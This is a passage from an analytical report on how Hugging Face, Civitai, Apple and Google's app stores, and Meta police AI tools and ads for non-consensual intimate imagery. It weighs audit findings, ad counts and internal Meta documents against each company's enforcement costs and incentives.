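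On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a demo can produce NCII. The researchers ran it on Hugging Face's demos, and it identified those that could. They believe that using such a system would substantially reduce the risk.

The prototype affects the economics of policing because it replaces a person's judgement with a routine check. If each test cost a dollar, an invented figure that is probably too high, and Hugging Face tested 10,000 image-editing demos every month, the bill would be $120,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of the company's estimated revenue. Staff would still have to deal with errors and appeals, which could cost more than the tests. Even so, expense alone seems unlikely to prevent a company of that size from checking its most popular demos.

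In June, deleting every editor that failed such a test would have removed seven of the nine leading models from Hugging Face. Hugging Face could instead require a demo's owner to add a filter, or it could put its own filter in front of every image-editing demo. Filters make mistakes and might block a swimwear designer or a medical illustrator, but these people could still download the model.

### Whom model creators hold responsible

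The people who make and upload models could do some of the policing themselves. Kang and colleagues asked 19 of them, all in the United States and nearly all hobbyists, about the hubs' rules. Twelve wanted hubs to act decisively against models capable of serious harm. The other seven had doubts about strict rules, mainly because they could not be sure their own models were safe.

Several creators thought their responsibility ended when they released a model. One, who makes realistic portrait models, accepted that he should build them safely and document them properly, but thought users were responsible for what they did with them. Another had found pornographic images that people had made with his model against his wishes. Creators cannot prevent such use once others can download the file, and they usually do not hear about it.

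Creators paid more attention to their own communities, often private chat groups, than to the hubs' written policies, and they took the threat of expulsion from those groups seriously. But the groups' rules mostly protected members from having their work copied or sold without credit. One group did not strictly enforce any ban on models for explicit abuse unless the abuse affected a member. Such a community will do little for a woman outside it, and a hub that leaves policing to its users is likely to get good protection against plagiarism but little protection against other misuse. Wagner and Cetinic think Civitai's design choices and community norms can increase tolerance of abuse while making the site less welcoming to some users.

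The interviews also suggest that strict rules could gain a hub some creators and lose it others. Some creators expected moderation to attract a wider public, and one who uploaded to Civitai felt uneasy about being seen there because of all the adult material. But a man who makes joke pictures of footballers for fans thought a ban on models of real people would be unfair to him, and another creator said that the community takes new restrictions very personally.

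Interviews with 19 volunteers cannot establish which group is larger. Kang and colleagues noticed that people in their pilot interviews tended to give respectable answers about responsibility, and they adjusted their questions to reduce this. A person who makes models for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is also unlikely to volunteer for a 75-minute video call about ethics. One participant, franker than most, said that "ethics are boring" and that audiences want sexually and politically offensive images, which creators supply to get attention.

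### Weak incentives or a hard judgement?

The hubs' best defence is that they cannot tell an abusive model from a useful one, and there is good evidence for this. In Wei and colleagues' data, 37% of the adult images on Civitai came from models without an adult label, so removing every model labelled adult would have left much of the supply in place. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the models they had found against the general models underlying them. On prompts matching each model's advertised use, the specialised models scored 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness and the general ones scored 3.07. The general models were clearly already capable of considerable harm, although an AI model did the scoring and the prompts covered violence and other subjects as well as sex.

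Consent is also difficult to check. Ghosh and colleagues found four bounties in which the buyer claimed, or seemed to claim, that the pictures showed himself or his wife. Civitai could not have verified this from the page.

Part of the problem also lies with the companies that train the general models. Stability AI filtered adult pictures out of the training data for the second version of Stable Diffusion, but appears to have included them again in a later one. Kamachee and colleagues counted 186 adult models on Civitai built on the filtered version, compared with 37,075 built on the first version and 19,015 on the later one. The gap is partly because users disliked the filtered version and built little of any kind with it, but adult models were also a smaller proportion of what they built. A developer's decision before release can evidently leave a hub with many fewer hard cases to handle.

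However, most of the models of real people in these counts were easy to identify. They had the person's name in the title, a "Celebrity" tag, or a label from Civitai's own system, and researchers found them by reading the listings. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited them. Civitai's rules did not clearly prohibit them until 2025, but that was a policy choice unrelated to the difficulty of recognising a named person.

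Hugging Face was also slow to act on models that others had already reported. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting by 404 Media that some models of real people stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. The cost of searching cannot explain the delay, so the company probably saw little to lose by waiting.

Civitai said that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce CSAM and was removing five to ten such models a month. *Deepfakes on Demand* found no models on either hub for making photorealistic pictures of minors, although it found thousands of models of adult women. The same staff handled the same kinds of files for CSAM and NCII, but CSAM carried a risk of federal prosecution that NCII models did not.

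This comparison supports the incentive explanation but does not prove it, because CSAM is also easier to judge. A child cannot consent, so a moderator only has to consider apparent age. Enforcement was also not complete everywhere. Wang and colleagues put 1,105 models across the eight hubs in a category for minors in sexual contexts, though that category does not separate realistic pictures from drawings.

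Weak incentives therefore seem to better explain the lax policing of models of named people, while the difficulty of judging a tool explains more about general image editors. The two companies' incentives probably differ. Civitai could have lost users if a crackdown on models of real people had spread to adult models in general. Hugging Face would have lost few paying customers by removing models of real people, so its inaction looks more like reluctance to devote money and attention to a problem that did it little harm.

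The hosted demos fall between these two cases. A general image editor is hard to judge from its file alone, but Hugging Face runs the demo and could check each picture it produces. Automatic testing can now cheaply find the demos that need such a check, so if Hugging Face still does not look for them, cost is probably not the main reason.

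## App stores: tests by researchers posing as customers

To find out whether Apple's and Google's bans on nudify apps work, researchers have to install the apps and try them. They could study celebrity models on Civitai by reading the listings, but an app maker who advertised an undressing feature would risk rejection. A research group at an American non-profit watchdog ran such tests three times in 2026.

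### The three audits

The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* describes the first audit, from January. The researchers searched each store using words for undressing and tested dozens of apps from the top results, then dozens more from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC. Using AI-generated pictures of women, they asked image and video generators to undress the women and face-swapping apps to put their faces on nude bodies. They tried only free features. Some apps had none, but their opening screens offered templates for showing women in various states of undress.

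The researchers found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress women. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that people had downloaded them 705 million times and spent $117 million in them.

The apps' safeguards were inconsistent. One maker's iPhone app blocked a request that its Android app carried out. Another app detected that it had made an adult picture and blurred it, but the user could reveal it with a tap. That app's developer released a stricter Android version on the day he replied to the researchers, so expense is very unlikely to have stopped him from doing it earlier.

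In April, researchers for the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* created new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone, entered seven search terms and tested the first ten apps for each, including paid placements. Apple's store returned 46 different apps, of which 18 (39%) could show a woman nude or scantily clad. Google's returned 49, of which 20 (41%) could do so.

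Both stores also ran advertisements for these apps. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement, sold and placed by Apple, for one of them. Two of the Google searches produced a row of dozens of sponsored apps, many of them blatantly pornographic. One offered a template for undressing people and told customers to upload a photograph of a real person. AppleInsider repeated one of the Apple searches, found the same advertised app, and made a sexual face swap without signing in or paying. Google had reason to know about the problem well before the audit, because 404 Media had reported in 2024 that searches for similar terms returned promoted results.

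The researchers recorded what each store suggested as they typed. Apple's suggestions led to nine apps that could digitally undress people, and Google's led to two. Software probably generates most of these suggestions from what other customers type, so they are weak evidence that anyone at either company wanted to promote the apps. But Apple's store made no suggestions for one of the bluntest search terms, which may mean that somebody at Apple had already blocked it.

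The April audit also shows that a store can learn little about an app from the name of the model inside it. Grok's own app refused to undress the women in the test pictures, so the researchers left it out of their count. But a chat app in Apple's store that used Grok to make images complied with a similar request. Its developer said he had not known Grok could produce such pictures, and tightened the app's settings.

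The third audit, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (October 2026), examined what a child could find. Researchers opened two accounts with each store in the name of a 13-year-old American boy and turned on parental controls for one account at each store. They then entered 14 search terms and tested the first 15 results for each. By then both stores had blocked four of the bluntest terms, and Apple had blocked a fifth. The remaining searches still led to 135 different apps.

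*Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that parental controls reduced the number of sexualized image apps that test accounts reached in Apple's store from 61 to 24. On Google Play, the account with controls reached 51 apps and the one without reached 47. The controls are unlikely to have made more apps available, so the difference probably comes from variation in search results. The controls on Google Play seem to have blocked very little.

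The researchers also controlled the linked parent account and approved a download whenever the app's rating allowed a 13-year-old to have it. A more careful parent might have refused some of the apps. The child's account could later buy paid features with gift cards without alerting the parent. Apple said that these purchases should have required approval and that it was investigating.

| | January | April | October |
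|---|---|---|---|
| Apps tested | Top results and a list from CNBC | First 10 results for 7 terms | First 15 results for 14 terms |
| Counted in Apple's store | 47 | 18 | 61, or 24 with parental controls |
| Counted on Google Play | 55 | 20 | 47, or 51 with parental controls |
| Different apps | 64 | 38 at most | 135 |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Customers' spending | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

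The table does not show a trend, because the researchers changed the search terms, the accounts and the number of results they tested. The October terms were broader and included ordinary phrases for photo and video editing. That probably explains why customers had spent an average of $29 million in each October app, compared with $1.8 million in each January app. A search for general editing tools will find some of the most popular apps in the store, and most of their customers may never use them to undress anyone in an image.

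The group's definition is also broad enough to cover apps that can put a clothed woman in a bikini or lingerie, and the group did not say how many of the 135 could produce full nudity. Apple objected to the label "nudify" for some of the editing apps. Two apps that had made nude pictures in January made only bikini pictures by April, but the group still called them nudify apps because it believed they continued to break Google's rule against degrading or objectifying people. The maker of a companion app replied that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition".

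Minnesota's law and the EU ban mainly cover intimate parts and explicit sexual activity, so most fake bikini pictures probably fall outside both. Fewer apps therefore expose a store to legal risk than the audits counted. A store can still reasonably forbid apps from making these pictures, because they can humiliate a schoolgirl.

### Age ratings

A 13-year-old can install these apps mainly because their age ratings permit it. Neither store tries an app to set its rating. Google told the researchers in April that the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings on Google Play, but according to the Tech Transparency Project, ratings in both stores rely on developers' descriptions of their own apps' content.

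Self-reporting is least reliable for the apps that most need to be kept from children. It may work well enough for a violent game, whose maker has little reason to hide the violence. But both stores ban nudify apps, so a maker who described one honestly would probably have it rejected instead of rated for adults. Describing it as a harmless photo editor gets it into the store and also makes it available to children.

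The April audit found 31 apps with age ratings that allowed minors to use them. Some apps also had very different ratings in the two stores. One face-swapping app in the January audit was rated for all ages on Google Play but for 17 and over in Apple's store. Google rated a video generator for ages 13 and over, while Apple rated it for 9 and over.

Some of the wrong ratings would have been easy to catch. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026) describes a face-swapping app from the October audit that was rated for ages four and up, although the picture advertising it showed a sex act. An employee could have corrected the rating after seeing the picture alone. The researchers bought a subscription to the app from a 13-year-old's account.

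Developers can change an app's age rating quickly when somebody asks about it. After the researchers contacted them in April, the developer of the chat app that used Grok raised its rating from 16 to 18, and the developer of a video app said it would change its rating from "Everyone" to 18 and over. An adult rating doesn't help the women pictured, but it may keep some of their classmates who are under 18 from getting the app.

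### How common such apps are

The April figure of about 40% is the share of apps that can undress people among the first results for terms that somebody looking for them might type. It measures how easily that person can find one. Each store lists well over a million apps, and the share of all those apps that can undress people is certainly far smaller. If the search engine worked perfectly for this person, the figure would be 100%, even if only a few dozen of these apps existed.

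The audits could also have missed many apps. Some makers charge for their most explicit features, and the January and April researchers tested only free features. Others avoid the words the researchers searched for, or show different features to different users. An audit of top search results cannot establish how many apps it missed.

Download figures do not show how much an app is used for abuse. An app with 10 million downloads may have only a few thousand customers who use it that way. One of the most explicit apps in the January audit, which undressed the woman in the test picture with a single tap, had just over 10,000 downloads. EconoTimes notes that the October test did not measure how many teenagers use the apps or whether they make images of minors.

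Daffalla and colleagues come closer to an estimate of prevalence, but only for face-swapping apps. They searched both stores for one neutral term, ignored advertisements, and collected all the results they could reach, about 210 apps from each store. They then tried to put four AI-generated faces (a light-skinned man and woman and a dark-skinned man and woman) onto matching nude bodies, paying for a subscription when an app required one.

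Researchers were able to test 155 apps, and 109 of them (70%) had no working safeguard. The news site Indicator reported that another 16 refused some attempts but not all, which leaves 30 that refused every time. The share without a working safeguard was 80% in Apple's store and 59% on Google Play, so Apple does not seem to be stricter with this kind of app, despite its reputation for stricter review.

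The 70% excludes 265 of the 420 apps. Some had no face-swapping feature, others accepted only the developer's own pictures or video, and others had crashed or left the store. If every excluded app were safe, which is unlikely, the share would still be 26%. None of the apps described itself as a nudification tool, and most had no terms of service that specifically prohibited this use. A store that read only the descriptions and terms would therefore learn very little, but it could learn a good deal by trying to swap four faces in each app.

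The Dutch report *10 Nudify websites examined* (Offlimits, 2025) found no apps in either store specifically aimed at making nude material, and concluded that Apple and Google had apparently banned them successfully. Offlimits looked for apps whose purpose was undressing people, whereas the American researchers counted any app that could do it. Both findings can be roughly right if the bans have removed most of the apps openly marketed for undressing and left those marketed as photo editors. The sponsored apps on Google Play in April show that the bans did not keep out all of the openly marketed ones.

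### What the stores earn

At the maximum commission of 30%, the two companies together would have earned about $35 million of the $117 million from the January audit over the apps' whole lives, close to the $36 million estimated earlier. Much of the spending may also have been unrelated to undressing people.

That is less than 0.02% of the two companies' combined revenue for a single year. This revenue includes iPhones and web advertising, which have little to do with the stores. But even if the two stores together earned only $10 billion a year in commission, an invented figure that is probably much too low, the apps' lifetime commission would be only about a third of 1% of one year's commission.

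The estimate omits what the stores earn from selling advertisements to the apps' makers, and the audits give no figure for this. But a maker would not normally spend more on advertising than it expects to earn from customers, so adding this revenue is unlikely to make the total large for companies the size of the stores' owners.

October's total of $3.9 billion is what customers spent in the 135 apps. Sherman treats it as Apple's and Google's own revenue, but at a 30% commission the stores' share would be at most about $1.2 billion over the apps' whole lives. That would still be a substantial sum, even for Apple or Google. The audit could not measure what customers were paying for, so it is unclear how much of the commission came from abuse. At the same 30% rate, the stores would have earned about $12 million from sexual images of real people if those made up 1% of the spending, and about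 $117 million if they made up 10%.

Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), a press release from the research group's parent organisation, suggests that this revenue may explain why the companies enforce their rules poorly. The advertisements give this some support, since a store that rejects such an advertiser loses both the advertising fee and the later commission. But the amounts in the January and April audits are very small for these companies, and both removed many of the apps soon after researchers or journalists reported them, which a company determined to keep the commission would have been slower to do.

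The expense of looking for the apps explains even less. The October searches could have returned at most 840 results, including repeat appearances of the same app. If testing each result cost $100 in staff time and subscription fees, testing them all would cost $84,000. Repeating this every month would cost about $1 million a year, which either company could easily afford.

However, the rough estimate of an app store's expected penalty in the United States was only $40,000 a year. A store that compared that amount with the cost of monthly tests would not run them. The tests are cheap, but until recently it cost even less to wait for a journalist to send a list of violating apps. This seems to explain the presence of small apps in the January and April audits better than profit does. It also fits what a Google spokesman, Dan Jackson, told the Tech Transparency Project in April, that the company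 investigates and acts when people report violations.

Profit may matter more for the popular editing apps in the October audit. Apple would lose far more commission and annoy many innocent users if it removed an app with hundreds of millions of downloads because some customers misuse it. By 28 September, the two companies had removed 31 of the 135 apps. They may have kept the others for the revenue, or because they disagreed that those apps broke the rules.

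Filters are an alternative to removing an app, as they are for hosted demos. A store that required the developer of a popular editing app to add them would keep nearly all of its commission. One developer told the researchers in April that it had been adding a moderation tool from OpenAI to its app. By then, the app refused a request similar to one it had carried out for the January audit. Apple did not change its guidelines to require this kind of prevention until October, so for most of the year it passed up a remedy that would have cost it very little revenue.

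### Apps that change after review

Apple instead attributes at least some of the apps to developers who add undressing features after review, a tactic it calls "bait-and-switch". It told the Tech Transparency Project in October that it removes these developers. An investigation by WIRED and AI Forensics, the group that tested Hugging Face's demos, soon found good evidence that some developers do this.

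The investigation, published on 2 November, found a network of apps that posed as language tutors, workout coaches or editors for pet photos. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the apps contacted a server, which determined whether a user saw the ordinary tool or a hidden deepfake generator. The investigators traced the network to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong. After they contacted the company, it removed signs of its connection to the apps. The operators also bought advertisements on Meta's platforms.

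*日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) reports that AI Forensics identified 444 linked app records, but those apps were not all in the stores at the same time. On 11 September, 27 were still on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store. The total of 444 is a better guide to how many apps the operators had produced than to how many a customer could have installed that day. Some commentary therefore exaggerates the apps' availability, such as Sherman's statement that Apple and Google continue to host a network of over 400 apps.

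Apple said that the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers later replaced the approved web content with pornography. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026). Before WIRED contacted Google, it had already removed most of the ones it hosted. Google did not comment.

This kind of disguise raises the cost of review. An app that stays the same needs only one inspection until its maker submits an update, but if the maker can change what customers see at any time, the store has to inspect the app repeatedly, under conditions like an ordinary customer's. Each inspection costs the store money, while the maker can change the content for almost nothing. Suppose a store lists two million apps and can check each one for $5. One round of checks would cost $10 million, and monthly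 rounds would cost $120 million a year, more than three times the commission estimated from the January audit.

A store would not need to check every app so often. Most apps do not edit pictures of people, and a language-tutoring app that starts sending photographs to an image generator is unusual enough to justify another check. The operators also reused parts of their network. AI Forensics found the 444 records by following links in the settings of related websites, and Apple found apps to remove after WIRED gave it a list of web domains. Once a store has identified one disguised app, finding others from the same network should therefore take much less work. Apple and Google also hold developers' account and payment details, which AI Forensics did not have.

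Apple's explanation is convincing for this network but much less so for the apps in the three audits. Some of those apps may also have changed after approval, but the researchers used new accounts, made plain requests, and often saw sexual templates as soon as they opened an app. Apple's reviewers could have found the same content by reopening the apps as ordinary customers, and advertisements sold by Apple could have led them to several of the apps.

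Google's account of how it polices apps changed somewhat during the year. In April, its spokesman described what the company does when others report violations. In October, he said that it acts when violations are "detected or reported", and 商傳媒 reports that Google also described regular preventive steps to find and remove harmful apps. Those steps may have included trying the apps as a customer would, but a 13-year-old's account with parental controls could still reach 51 of them.

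## Social platforms: advertising records and internal documents

Makers of nudify apps can hide an app's purpose from app store reviewers, but they have to reveal it to customers somewhere, and many do so in advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, says it reviews advertisements before they run. It also keeps a searchable archive of them, so researchers can count some of the ads that pass review. Reuters has obtained internal documents, a rarer kind of evidence, that show how much revenue Meta was prepared to lose by enforcing its advertising rules.

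### What the Ad Library records

Meta launched the archive, called the Ad Library, in 2018. An entry shows an advertisement's text and pictures, the dates it ran and the Facebook page behind it. When Meta removes an advertisement for breaking a rule, it often names the rule in the entry.

Entries for the European Union contain more information because the DSA requires large platforms to state who paid for and who benefited from each advertisement. Meta also reports how many people an advertisement reached in the EU and the UK, and keeps these entries for a year. In the United States, most entries disappear as soon as the advertisement stops running, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The exceptions are advertisements about elections, politics and social issues. Anyone who wants to know what Americans saw last month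 therefore has to look for advertisements that also ran in Europe, so any count is a minimum.

The payer's name listed for an ad often doesn't identify who paid for it. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*, an investigation with the non-profit American Sunlight Project, found payers with names such as "ddd" and "111". Disclosures were more accurate in Singapore and Taiwan, which both require Meta to verify advertisers, so Meta can evidently collect better names when it is legally required to.

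Meta can also influence what a search of the archive finds. Reuters reporters obtained company documents from the past several years, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints their articles. In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser. Its staff identified the words and celebrity names people in Japan used to search the Ad Library for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. According to the documents, the aim was to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta later built keyword lists for other countries.

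A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that there is nothing misleading about this, because an advertisement deleted from the library also disappears from the platform. That is true of each advertisement, but if staff concentrate on the terms that officials search for, the archive will look cleaner than the platform is. The work in Japan fits very well with the theory's prediction that a host worried mainly about its reputation would police most strictly what journalists can check. It is also another reason to treat counts from the archive as minimums.

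### Counts of nudify advertisements

The news site Indicator found that Meta ran more than 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers in 2025. In the weeks after 4 December, Indicator identified at least 4,431, which led to 13 websites and six apps. Some of these seem to have been frauds that took customers' money and never produced the promised picture.

In September 2026, Indicator reported another 11,336 advertisements since February, 85.7% of which Meta had eventually removed. Removing an advertisement after a few days has limited effect, because by then it has brought in customers and Meta has charged for it.

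At least 5,909 of the 11,336 advertisements (52%) promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and shared with Meta. Checking a new advertisement's link against a list of known domains is one of the easiest forms of review. Meta replied that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around moderation. That is a reasonable explanation for missing advertisers who keep changing their names and addresses, but it explains much less about those who returned under an identity already reported to Meta.

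Blocking advertisements would probably do more to stop new nudification services and first-time customers than to close the established businesses. Some services depend heavily on advertising, and 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic* describes one that depended on it almost completely. However, Indicator found that the advertisers were mostly smaller services, and that the largest rely on referrals from pornography sites and on repeat customers. Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University, also expects a limited effect. Purnell (2026), in *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says*, reports that more than half of the 557 American teenagers in a survey Steel led said they had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves or someone else, and that many already know how to reach such tools directly.

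### GatherOne and the resellers

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can still advertise on them to people abroad. Most do so through 11 agencies that Meta has authorised, known as resellers. A reseller places advertisements for its clients and receives a commission of about 10% from Meta.

GatherOne is one of the 11. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* (July 2026) searched EU entries for accounts that named GatherOne, or its Hong Kong company, as advertiser and payer. It found 210 Facebook pages that had run 30,800 advertisements for face-swapping and other AI apps.

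The researchers then installed apps to test what they could do, and confirmed that 43 of the pages had run over 7,600 advertisements for apps able to nudify women, about a quarter of the total. As in the group's app store audits, this includes apps that only undress women down to a bikini. However, the researchers tried only free features, and some of the advertised apps had left the stores before they could be tested. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on how one defines a nudify app.

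Meta removed advertisements from 179 of the 210 pages for breaking its rules on sexual content, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising afterwards. One page ran 340 more advertisements after Meta removed one of its advertisements under the policy on child sexual exploitation. In January 2026, Meta gave GatherOne four awards for its performance.

GatherOne told the researchers that it had suspended new advertising accounts for nudify, face-swap and AI girlfriend services. Meta said that advertisers who break its rules risk cancelled advertisements, financial penalties and closed accounts. These statements are compatible with the researchers' findings, since Meta did remove advertisements. However, it continued to deal with the agency that kept supplying them.

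Greece Fact Check's *From Facebook to Google Play* (2026), a smaller European study that did not start from GatherOne, found a similar pattern. It collected 33 sexually explicit Facebook ads for 20 services. Sixteen of the services were on Google Play and one was in Apple's store, and nearly all were described there as general tools for making pictures and videos. Those paying for the ads included GatherOne's Hong Kong company and another reseller, Meetsocial. The fact-checkers did not test whether the apps worked as advertised.

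Meta is in a better position than the app stores to identify an app's intended use. A store may see only a harmless description of an app, while Meta sees the ads its maker paid for, which promote it for undressing people. If Meta shared the ads it rejected with Apple and Google, they would know which apps to review again.

### Advertisements for the disguised apps

The largest count comes from AI Forensics, which studied the network of apps that posed as pet-photo editors and language tutors. 林 reports that AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 advertisements since January 2026 that matched the network's pattern. The researchers matched them partly by wording and did not test each one, so this count is less certain than the Tech Transparency Project's. The advertisements were also part of the disguise. In one case that AI Forensics examined, people who installed the app from the store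 saw ordinary editing tools, while those who arrived from a Meta advertisement could see the sexual ones.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026), Meta said it had banned the Hong Kong company behind the network from advertising in 2025, after the company ignored a cease-and-desist letter. The advertisements continued under false payer names. After journalists supplied a list of domains, Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. A ban on a company has little effect if the company can open another account without proving its identity.

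| Count | Period | Advertisements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 2025 | Over 25,000 | Nudifiers |
| Indicator | February to September 2026 | 11,336 | Services that promise to undress people or put them in sexual videos |
| Tech Transparency Project | Found April to June 2026 | Over 7,600 | Apps that researchers tested, placed under GatherOne's name |
| AI Forensics | From January 2026 | Over 84,000 | Advertisements matching one network's pattern |

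Nobody has checked how far these counts overlap, so adding them together would be wrong. But Indicator could connect only about 40 of its 11,336 advertisements to GatherOne, which suggests that each investigation missed most of what the other found.

Even 84,000 advertisements would not earn Meta much, because most reach few people. The 4,215 that Indicator and the American Sunlight Project found in the second half of 2025 reached 359,547 people in the EU and UK, an average of 85 each. The investigators put the worldwide total well above a million. If it was five million and Meta earned five cents per person (both invented figures), the advertisements brought in $250,000. At the same rate, 84,000 advertisements, about 20 times as many, would bring in $5 million, or 0.003% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

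Revenue from nudify advertisements therefore can't explain why they stay on the platform, but revenue from the resellers could. Chinese advertisers paid Meta $18.4 billion in 2024, 11% of its total revenue, and the Tech Transparency Project cites an estimate that one reseller, Meetsocial, sold $2.24 billion of advertising on Meta's platforms. If Meta dropped a reseller over nudify advertisements, it would risk losing all the other advertising that reseller sells.

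### Advertisements containing CSAM

A September 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project identified the 332 advertisements containing CSAM that Chiu raised with Meta. All had passed Meta's review that year. Most began with a photograph of a child, which AI then animated into a sex act. At least several of the children were real. Chiu wrote that his office had independently reviewed many of the advertisements.

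The advertisements reached about 29,000 people in the EU and 6,800 in the UK. Meta doesn't publish this figure for the United States, where 262 of them also ran. Nearly all promoted AI apps, and 182 led to apps in Apple's store that the researchers confirmed could digitally undress people or put them into sex videos.

The researchers reported 129 of the advertisements while they were still running. Meta took at least a week to answer. It replied that 73 did not break its rules and that it had already removed the other 56. One advertisement that used a real child's picture had reached four people in the EU when the researchers reported it, and reached 330 more before Meta took it down. But when the researchers sent Meta their findings on 2 September, as publication approached, the company removed within hours all 149 advertisements still visible in the archive.

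Fear of federal prosecution may explain why Civitai was stricter about CSAM than about other models, but Meta faces the same criminal law. The videos often opened with a snippet of adult pornography, which also breaks Meta's advertising rules. Meta's automated review may be poor at recognising such videos, but it should have stopped them for the pornography without having to identify a child.

Meta had mislabelled many of the advertisements it did remove. For 113 of them, the archive listed rules on adult content, or no specific rule, until the researchers pointed this out. This may have been careless sorting, but the duty to report CSAM begins with knowledge, so a system that classifies a child's picture as adult nudity also means the company has to make fewer reports. The labels alone can't show whether anyone intended this.

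### The Meta documents

The documents Reuters obtained are the most direct evidence of how a large host weighs enforcement against income. They concern scams and banned goods, not nudify apps, so applying them to nudify advertisements is an inference.

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The category included illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. A narrower group of scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year.

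Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. At 95%, banning 20 such advertisers would remove 19 fraudsters and one honest business, so a company that is indifferent between banning and not banning at that threshold treats losing the honest business as 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudster. A company that minded both mistakes equally would ban at 50%. Few people would want the threshold that low, since a wrongful ban can ruin a small shop, but Meta's calculation includes the harm to the fraudsters' victims only through complaints and fines.

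Meta was more lenient with larger advertisers. It blocked small advertisers only after its systems had flagged them for financial fraud at least eight times, but left some large accounts open after more than 500 strikes.

Meta sells advertising space by auction, and it made probable fraudsters below the 95% threshold bid higher to win. The host in Hua and Spier's model also deters harmful firms through its price, but it charges everyone the same, whereas Meta could charge only suspects more. Suspects who stayed paid Meta extra, but Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, which suggests that some left.

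According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. Honest advertisements blocked by mistake counted towards the limit. If scams and banned goods still supplied 10% of revenue, they brought in about $9 billion over those six months, and the limit was 1.5% of that.

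The limit probably allowed more enforcement than this comparison implies. When Meta blocks a bidder in an auction, the next-highest bidder takes the ad slot, so Meta loses only the difference between the two bids. This would help explain how executives could also plan to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. If Meta lost every dollar that blocked advertisers would have paid, that cut of 2.8 percentage points would be nearly 19 times the limit.

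### Meta's figures in the decision rule

Outsiders usually have to guess the amounts in the decision rule, *pF* + *R* ≥ *C* + *V*. For Meta, the articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes give estimates of nearly all of them.

Meta was certain it would be fined for scam advertisements and expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to a document from November 2024, scam advertisements with "higher legal risk", such as those that falsely claimed to represent a celebrity or a brand, earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months, which would almost certainly exceed "the cost of any regulatory settlement". The document also records that Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulatory action was impending.

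Meta also estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion and that blocking those who remained unverified might reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. A 4.8% loss would have been $7.9 billion in 2024.

The table treats every amount as a yearly one and assumes, generously, that each measure would avoid all of the expected fines.

| | Removing the scam advertisements with higher legal risk | Verifying every advertiser |
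|---|---|---|
| Fines avoided | +$1.0bn | +$1.0bn |
| Cost of the work | Not included | −$2.0bn |
| Revenue given up | −$7.0bn | −$7.9bn |
| Total before reputation | −$6.0bn | −$8.9bn |

On these figures, removing the riskiest scam advertisements would pay for itself only if Meta expected at least $6 billion of damage to its reputation otherwise, and verification only if it expected at least $8.9 billion. The revenue loss is an upper estimate because of the auction, but even half of it would far exceed the fines. A company that cared only about money would have acted much as the documents describe.

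Verification could pay for itself if Meta faced larger liability. Meta calculated that rules making it pay for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain might cost it as much as $9.3 billion. If verification avoided all of that as well as the fines, the total in the table's last column would change from a loss of $8.9 billion to a gain of $400 million. But in Meta's own tests, verification cut scam advertisements by at most 29% in the markets that required it. If it avoided only 29% of the fines and the liability, Meta would still be $6.9 billion worse off.

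Taiwanese regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying, so Meta verified its advertisers. It recovered much of the lost revenue because its software showed the blocked advertisements to people in other countries. Meta acknowledged in a March 2025 document that the harm moved to those countries too. A researcher looking only at Taiwan would miss this displacement within a single host.

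Meta's work on China suggests that it could have done more without waiting for a regulator. Meta calculated that about 19% of its Chinese revenue in 2024 came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. The team was then told to pause after what one document calls an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", and Meta disbanded it. By the middle of 2025, the share had returned to about 16%.

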